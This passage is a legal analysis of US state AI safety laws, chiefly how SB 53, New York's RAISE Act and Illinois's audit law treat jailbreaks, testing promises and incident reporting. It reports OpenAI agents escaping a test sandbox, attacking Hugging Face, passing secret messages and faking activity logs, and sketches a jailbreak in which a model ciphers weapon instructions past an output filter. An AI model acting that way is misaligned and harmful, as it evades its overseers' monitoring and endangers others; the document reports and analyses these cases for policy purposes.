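The Act doesn't mention red-teaming or jailbreaks. In theory, a developer could meet the requirement on safeguards by describing a review that involves no attacks, although its framework would look strange next to its competitors'. Similarly, the Act requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but a developer that rarely hires any could try to comply by saying so.

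SB 53 turns a voluntary test into a legal duty once a company promises it in its published framework. Suppose the framework promises outside testers ten business days with each new model. The Act doesn't require ten days, but the company breaks the law if it makes that promise and then gives the testers six. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that six days was too short to find the important flaws, or that anyone was harmed. The company's calendar and access logs should show whether it kept its promise.

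With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, states how far third-party evaluators were involved, and describes other steps it took under the framework. The developer can publish this in a system card, the technical and safety report that many companies already release with a model. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The developer must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

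### False statements, penalties and who may sue

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so someone injured after a jailbreak can't recover it, although other laws may give that person a claim. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act's 3% maximum would be $300 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. Skipping the same promised test on four models is plausibly four violations, but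 it wouldn't be sensible to count one skipped ten-day test as ten.

The Act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, and they can sue if it does. Such reports may be the most practical way for the state to learn that a developer skipped a test, since outsiders see only a summary. Unlike the Illinois law, the Act does not require an outside audit. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes rules for designating and registering auditors, with the registry due by 2029.

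### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose company A promises in its safety framework to give outside testers 20 business days with a version of the model without filters, while company B promises "appropriate external input". A falls behind schedule and gives its testers 15 days. B emails a consultant two questions. A has tested far more thoroughly, but only A has clearly broken the law. A lawyer would probably advise A to make its next framework less specific, like B's.

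A developer can also weaken the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one. It also doesn't specify which version applies if a developer weakens a promise, releases a model the next day and publishes the change three weeks later. A court might refuse to let the developer rely on an unpublished change, since the purpose of the law is transparency, but the text is ambiguous.

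Publication can help outsiders compare companies, though the report on each model is more useful for this than the framework. B can keep its promise vague, but when it releases a model it has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Customers and journalists can then see that A gave the evaluators 15 days and B gave them almost nothing. The comparison is still rough, because the law requires only summaries and sets no common method of measurement.

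Comparison also has to change what a company does, and there is some evidence that it isn't enough to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July 2026. The companies retreated even though outsiders noticed. This doesn't show that SB 53 caused the retreat, and competition between the companies is an obvious alternative explanation.

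The ban on false statements would stop B from advertising "extensive independent testing", but "appropriate external input" is too vague to be plainly false. The duty to publish a compliant framework is a greater risk to B, because the Act requires a description of how the company approaches each subject, and courts must interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes. A framework would probably fail if it named no capability thresholds, but it might well pass if it named them and stayed vague about how long or how hard anyone attacks the safeguards.

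The objection is therefore largely right about incentives. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to lie about testing, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid precise promises, because those are easier to enforce. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report a few specific facts, such as how many days outside testers had and what access they got, while still letting developers choose the tests.

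### The jailbreak example under SB 53

A jailbreak that a stranger has published and nobody has yet used to cause harm will rarely be a reportable incident. The Act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
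- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Jailbreaking a model with a prompt doesn't touch the weights, so it isn't the first kind of incident. The second and third kinds require actual harm, and only the fourth can occur before anyone is hurt. The legislators presumably had in mind a model that deceives its developer without being asked, but the wording may also cover some jailbreaks. For example, a user might get a model to write weapon instructions in a cipher to get past the output filter. The model would then arguably be using deception to subvert monitoring, and a technique that reliably produced such instructions could demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk. A developer would reply that the user did the deceiving. Deception that a developer deliberately elicits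 in an evaluation doesn't count.

Now suppose the user uses the third jailbreak to make a chemical weapon that injures 12 people. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have 15 days to report that its model was involved in serious harm to people's health. In California, a developer might never have to report the harm. On the most natural reading, the second kind of incident doesn't apply, because 12 injuries fall short of the catastrophe that the Act describes.

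The third kind applies only if a jailbreak is a "loss of control". The Act's findings separate malicious uses from malfunctions, and "loss of control" fits more naturally with malfunctions, since a jailbroken model is under the attacker's control. Still, a jailbreak is a loss of control in one sense, because the model does what the developer tried to prevent.

If the weapon seriously injures 60 people and the model gave expert-level help that materially contributed to the attack, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline may not apply when staff learn that a user is about to release the weapon, because nobody has been harmed yet and the event may not meet the definition of a critical safety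 incident, though any responsible company would call the police anyway.

Whether the developer broke its own framework is a separate question that doesn't depend on the scale of the harm. The developer tested for three weeks and repaired two jailbreaks. If its framework promised four weeks, or promised that outsiders would attack each repair and none did, it broke the law on the day it released the model. If its release report also said that outsiders had verified the repairs, that would probably be a second violation. The third jailbreak would matter here only because it prompted someone to investigate.

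The framework might also contain promises about what the developer will do after release. If it commits the developer to investigate any public universal jailbreak within five days, and staff ignored this one for six weeks, the developer broke that promise. If the framework says only that the company "monitors for emerging threats", a single employee reading a forum might be enough to keep the promise.

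A promise about results is riskier for the company. A framework might say that the company won't release a model unless its safeguards withstand 100 hours of expert attack. If they passed that test, a jailbreak four months later doesn't show that the company broke its promise. If the framework instead says that safeguards "will prevent" weapons assistance, the harm itself is strong evidence of a breach. Companies have good reason to avoid the second wording, which would also be misleading because nobody can guarantee complete resistance.

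### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned an ambiguous promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the High threshold, but was taking precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

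The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the High rating also triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the system card, and its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

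The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. Its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but although it couldn't measure autonomy properly either, it treated the lack of positive evidence as enough to go without the additional safeguards.

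OpenAI could rely on the system card's explanation if it only clarified what the framework had always meant. But if the explanation changed the meaning, OpenAI had made a material modification and had to publish a revised framework with a justification. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 doesn't say whether they should interpret safety frameworks the same way. Doing so would remove much of the incentive to write them vaguely.

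Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Six months later, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

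### The Hugging Face breach and the Attorney General's lawsuit

At a hearing on 10 August 2026 about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident plainly did not fit three of the four kinds that must be reported.

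The fourth kind, deception against the developer, deserved more attention. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was instead measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED reported that it did. Mission Local, citing METR's later investigation, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks very much like deception to subvert monitoring. The harder condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could say that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. The official spoke before METR published its findings, but the case for a mandatory report was stronger than his answer suggested.

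Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, asked California in August to extend SB 53. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says such rules could protect established companies from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway.

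California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

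These accusations closely resemble breaches of SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a framework that covers internal use. But the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's enforcement clause allows only a civil penalty, while Bonta is also asking for court orders to make OpenAI change how it tests. SB 53 also penalises a company for breaking its published framework, so the law might not cover a promise that OpenAI made only in an internal policy.

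## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: faster reporting and outside audits

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definitions and its duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill, in June 2025, that would have barred developers from releasing some models.

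### The bill New York passed in June 2025

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk. Both were outcome duties, so a court could have found a breach even if the developer had kept all its promises.

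The bill also required developers to write and implement a safety protocol that described in detail how they tested for unreasonable risk, including whether people could misuse or modify the model. The protocol also had to describe security measures against misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". The bill didn't mention jailbreaks or red-teaming, but developers would find it hard to test for misuse without having someone try to misuse the model.

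Senate Bill 8828, the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed this text and replaced it:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer describes its own and must apply them as described |
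| Testing | Protocol must set out tests for misuse and modification | Framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and reviews safeguards |
| Test records | Detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended law lowers the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it reaches fewer companies. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, while the amended law's main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that had spent $300 million on training and had annual revenue of $50 million would have needed a protocol under the June bill but needs no framework under the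 amended law.

Under the June bill, a reportable "safety incident" included the critical failure of a technical control, or unauthorised use of a model, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A published jailbreak that reliably produced weapon instructions would plausibly have qualified, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it, even if no one had been hurt. The amended law uses California's narrower definition, under which a published jailbreak rarely counts until it has caused a catastrophe.

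If the user had then caused critical harm, the June bill would have attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the user's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. The developer must also have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. A court would therefore have had to examine whether better testing could have caught the third jailbreak. Under the amended law, the court would compare the testing with the framework.

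### Why the bill changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

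She had a point, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, and a developer facing a $10 million fine would want to know which risks counted. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and the legislature could have specified what the tests should consist of, as the EU Code of Practice does. Instead, the amendment removed the vague duties, and its specific requirements mainly concerned what developers must publish.

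Lobbying probably mattered too. Hochul's draft replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, which AI companies had been urging New York to follow, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, campaigned over the bill for three months and donated to Hochul's re-election.

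That doesn't show that the money changed Hochul's mind. Sources quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said her changes went further than New York's technology lobby had wanted, and one saw little difference between signing the redraft and vetoing the bill. Hochul argued publicly that New York and California would have a common standard, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

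City & State (2025) reported that legislative leaders strengthened Hochul's proposal before she signed the bill. For example, an unnamed source had told Axios that her draft dropped incident reporting, but the final law requires it.

### What New York adds to California's law

New York's RAISE Act requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If staff have the facts on Monday and a committee reaches its conclusion on Friday, it is unclear from the text which day counts. It should be Monday, since a developer could otherwise delay the report by delaying the meeting. Illinois avoids the problem by counting only from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

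The faster deadline helps only with incidents that developers must report. New York's regulators will hear about a catastrophic attack 12 days sooner than California's might, but smaller attacks may still go unreported in both states. Regulators would have learned more from a broader definition of an incident than they will from a shorter deadline.

New York's wording may do more than California's to discourage vague promises. California's SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that promises only "appropriate external input" from testers would have a harder time defending that phrase in New York. Illinois returned to California's wording.

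New York also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. DIGIT can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. DWT notes that California gave its agency no such broad power. DIGIT could plausibly require every developer to publish how many days outside testers had and what access they got, which would make frameworks easier to compare. It would have a weaker case for prescribing the tests themselves, because the legislature had just removed the bill's testing duties.

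DIGIT is still small. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit, which is hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Developers fund DIGIT, which can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't register.

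Only the Attorney General can seek the larger fines, which are small and well below what the bill first proposed. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March 2025, capped fines for a first violation at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and fines for later violations at 15%. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one.

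### Illinois: who audits, and what they can see

The March 2025 version of the RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, but the clause was gone by June. Illinois enacted a similar requirement in SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

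Illinois's statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in stages. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay also allows time to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

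The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

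These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but they don't clearly stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer might qualify, since the Act expressly allows payment for the work. The EU Code is stricter on this point because it requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the developer.

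The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, so an auditor who wanted to query the model, or a version of it without filters, would have to argue that this was reasonably necessary to check compliance.

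Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This would likely cover a description of a jailbreak that still works. Withholding such details would often be sensible, but the public may then learn least about the most serious weaknesses. The Attorney General won't necessarily see more, because the developer may also redact the copy it provides on request.

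### Does the audit test the model?

The Illinois audit examines whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to attack the model or judge how well it resists attack.

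Suppose the developer in the jailbreak example had promised in its framework that outsiders would attack every fix, and none did. The auditor would probably find this in the test logs and have to report it as a deviation. If the framework had promised only "appropriate external input", the developer could get a clean report even if anyone could jailbreak the model in ten minutes.

An audit can come closer to a test of the model if the developer has promised specific results. If the framework commits the company to release a model only after its safeguards have withstood 100 hours of expert attack, the auditor has to check that they did. The Act leaves the choice of method to the auditor, who could read the records or repeat part of the test. Financial auditors sometimes repeat a company's own checks, and AI auditors may come to do the same. The ban on misleading statements could have a similar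 effect. If a release report says that testers found no universal jailbreak, the auditor should at least compare that statement with what the testers wrote.

The audit is still an improvement on SB 53, under which outsiders see only summaries and the state may depend on an employee to reveal a skipped test. From 2028, an outside auditor will examine the developer's records every year, even if no one has complained. A developer that doesn't commission the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

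The audit also strengthens the incentive to promise little, because a precise promise becomes riskier when an auditor checks it every year. In May 2026, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a New York bill that tries to address this (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require an outside verifier to identify each year where a framework needs more clarity and detail. The verifier would publish the summary itself, the state could inspect the unredacted report, and from 2029 developers could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT. A public statement that a company's promises are too vague to check would give the company at least some reason to make them more precise.

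### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders more access than Illinois will require, through embedded assessments like the one METR carried out in March 2026. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

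OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These evaluators can investigate whether a model or a company's practices are dangerous, including in ways that no framework mentions. They differ from bank examiners, though, because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. A developer that disliked an embedded evaluator's findings could presumably let the agreement lapse. An Illinois auditor has a narrower job, but a developer that refused an audit would break the law.

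The Illinois statute doesn't seem to prevent the same organisation from both testing a developer's models and auditing the developer, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other. However, if a developer's framework promised outside testing and METR had done it, METR would be auditing whether the developer had kept a promise that depended on METR's own work. The statute requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't prohibit this one.

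### Complying through a federal standard

Both states let a developer meet a federal standard instead of some or all of the state's own requirements. New York's clause covers only incident reporting. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in follows the federal rules and sends DIGIT copies of its reports. It must still publish a framework and follow it.

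The Illinois clause goes further, because a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the Act as a whole. Its conditions are also harder to meet. The federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. It is less clear whether a developer would still have to publish a framework if the federal standard required audits and incident reports but no published framework. The Act treats the developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and a court could read that phrase either way.

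In both states, a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. Since guidance documents qualify as federal standards, a state could in principle enforce voluntary federal guidance against any company that chose to rely on it.

The Trump administration's voluntary framework for frontier models is a poor candidate for a state to certify as equivalent to its own law. The framework concerns early government access to models, and its text is still unpublished.

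### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. The administration later published a National Policy Framework that calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

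An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but only a court ruling or valid federal legislation can cancel it. Developers should therefore plan to comply in January.

The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly don't conflict, although a White House official told Spangler in September that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The three laws share nearly all their definitions, a single framework could satisfy all of them, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The audit adds cost but doesn't conflict with anything in the other two states.

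The official's other argument, that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy, is stronger. A developer can't sensibly run one safety programme for Illinois and another for everyone else, so an audit required by Illinois will in practice cover how the company manages its models everywhere. Congress could reasonably decide that it should make that choice instead. But it hasn't yet replaced the state duties with a national one, and overriding them first would leave frontier developers with hardly any binding American rules on testing.

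Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A law that only removed state rules now looks unlikely to pass. A compromise that replaced state rules with national safety duties seems more plausible.

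Some of those duties could go beyond the state laws. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

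## Colorado, Texas and proposed bills: testing as a legal defence

Colorado and Texas both passed AI laws that give a company a defence against a suit by the state's Attorney General if it discovered its violation by red-teaming (attacking its own system). Colorado repealed its version before it took effect, so only the Texas defence is in force. Neither defence prevented injured people from claiming damages. Bills in California, Illinois and Congress would have protected developers against those claims too, but none of those protections has become law.

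### Colorado's defence, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that built or used AI systems for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Only the Attorney General could enforce the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The Act gave companies an affirmative defence, which let a company that had broken the rule escape liability by proving certain facts. The company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red-teaming as NIST uses those terms. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework combined with the international standard ISO/IEC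 42001. Such frameworks describe how an organisation should find and manage risks, but they don't set a test score that a model must reach.

Suppose a lender's testers had submitted pairs of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's age, and found that the model rejected older people more often. This check would probably count as red-teaming under NIST's broad definition. If the lender had retrained the model and was following the framework, it would have had a good defence. If a newspaper had found the problem first, the lender would have struggled to use the defence however quickly it reacted, unless the newspaper's complaint counted as feedback the lender had invited.

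No company ever used the defence. Colorado had postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court. The US Justice Department sided with xAI on 24 April, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement three days later. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

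Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It keeps transparency and documentation duties for automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, but drops the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls the loss of the defences less significant than it appears. That seems right, if only because a company doesn't need a defence for breaching a duty that no longer exists.

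### Texas: red-teaming without a framework

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the act prohibits only a few intentional harms. A company may not build or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also may not build one with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The act also bans intentionally creating systems that hold sexual conversations while posing as a child.

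The statute, which appears in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework

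The framework condition applies only to the last of these. A company that finds a violation by red-teaming therefore doesn't have to show that it follows NIST's guidance, although it would have had to in Colorado. It needs to prove that it discovered the violation through testing, so dated test logs would be its main evidence.

The defence also doesn't expressly require the company to fix the violation. A separate section requires the Attorney General to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and bars the lawsuit if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. On a literal reading of the defence, a company could find a violation through red-teaming, ignore the notice, and still escape liability. A court would probably resist that reading, since such a company would have no reason to use the 60 days.

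It is hard to see when a developer would need this defence, because the bans depend on the company's intent and red-teaming tests only the model's behaviour. If testers find that a chatbot encourages suicide, the company has broken the law only if it intended that result, in which case it would hardly have needed testing to find out. The defence makes more sense in a large company where one team deliberately builds something illegal and another team finds it. For most developers, test records will probably be more useful as evidence that they never had the forbidden intent.

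Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't. A continuing violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Attorney General can't seek a penalty over an undeployed system, so a developer risks no penalty under this law for what it finds before release.

The defence doesn't apply to private claims, because it protects a defendant in "an action under this section", which only the Attorney General can bring. The law also provides that it creates no private right of action "for a violation of this chapter or any other law". The most natural reading is that nobody can base a private claim on the chapter. A developer might argue that "or any other law" blocks other lawsuits too, but a legislature that meant to abolish negligence suits would probably have said so more clearly.

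### Ohio's earlier defence against private claims

Ohio had already gone further for cybersecurity in 2018. Its Data Protection Act lets a business defend itself by showing that it kept a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The defence can defeat tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that poor security led to a breach of personal data, including claims by customers whose data leaked. It doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, and the Act doesn't require businesses to have such a programme.

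A legislature that copied Ohio's approach for jailbreaks would have less to build on. When Ohio acted, cybersecurity frameworks already described familiar controls, such as limiting who can open a database. There is no comparable agreement on how to judge safeguards against jailbreaks. GovAI identified this gap for biological misuse. A court would therefore have to decide whether a developer had conformed to guidance that does not settle the most important measurement, which is how well the safeguards work.

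### California's SB 813: from immunity to evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed that California's Attorney General designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

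By 1 May, legislators had reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. This protected developers much less, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, though it might still have helped a developer defeat a weak case early. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a certificate that the private body had withdrawn before then would not have counted.

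Legislators later removed the presumption too. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed what remained of the bill (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can therefore point to the audit in court, but the claimant can still argue that it missed the weakness that led to the harm.

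Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In August, the software industry group BSA objected that California risked diverging from international standards. Its objection concerned the verification scheme, because the bill no longer promised legal protection by then.

### The RISE Act: immunity when professionals use AI

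The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil liability for their product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. This immunity would override claims under state law.

In return, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require the developer to publish two documents before deployment. One is a model card that covers matters such as evaluation methods, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's competitors do. The other is the model specification, which includes hidden system instructions and the guidance used in training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and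 failure modes.

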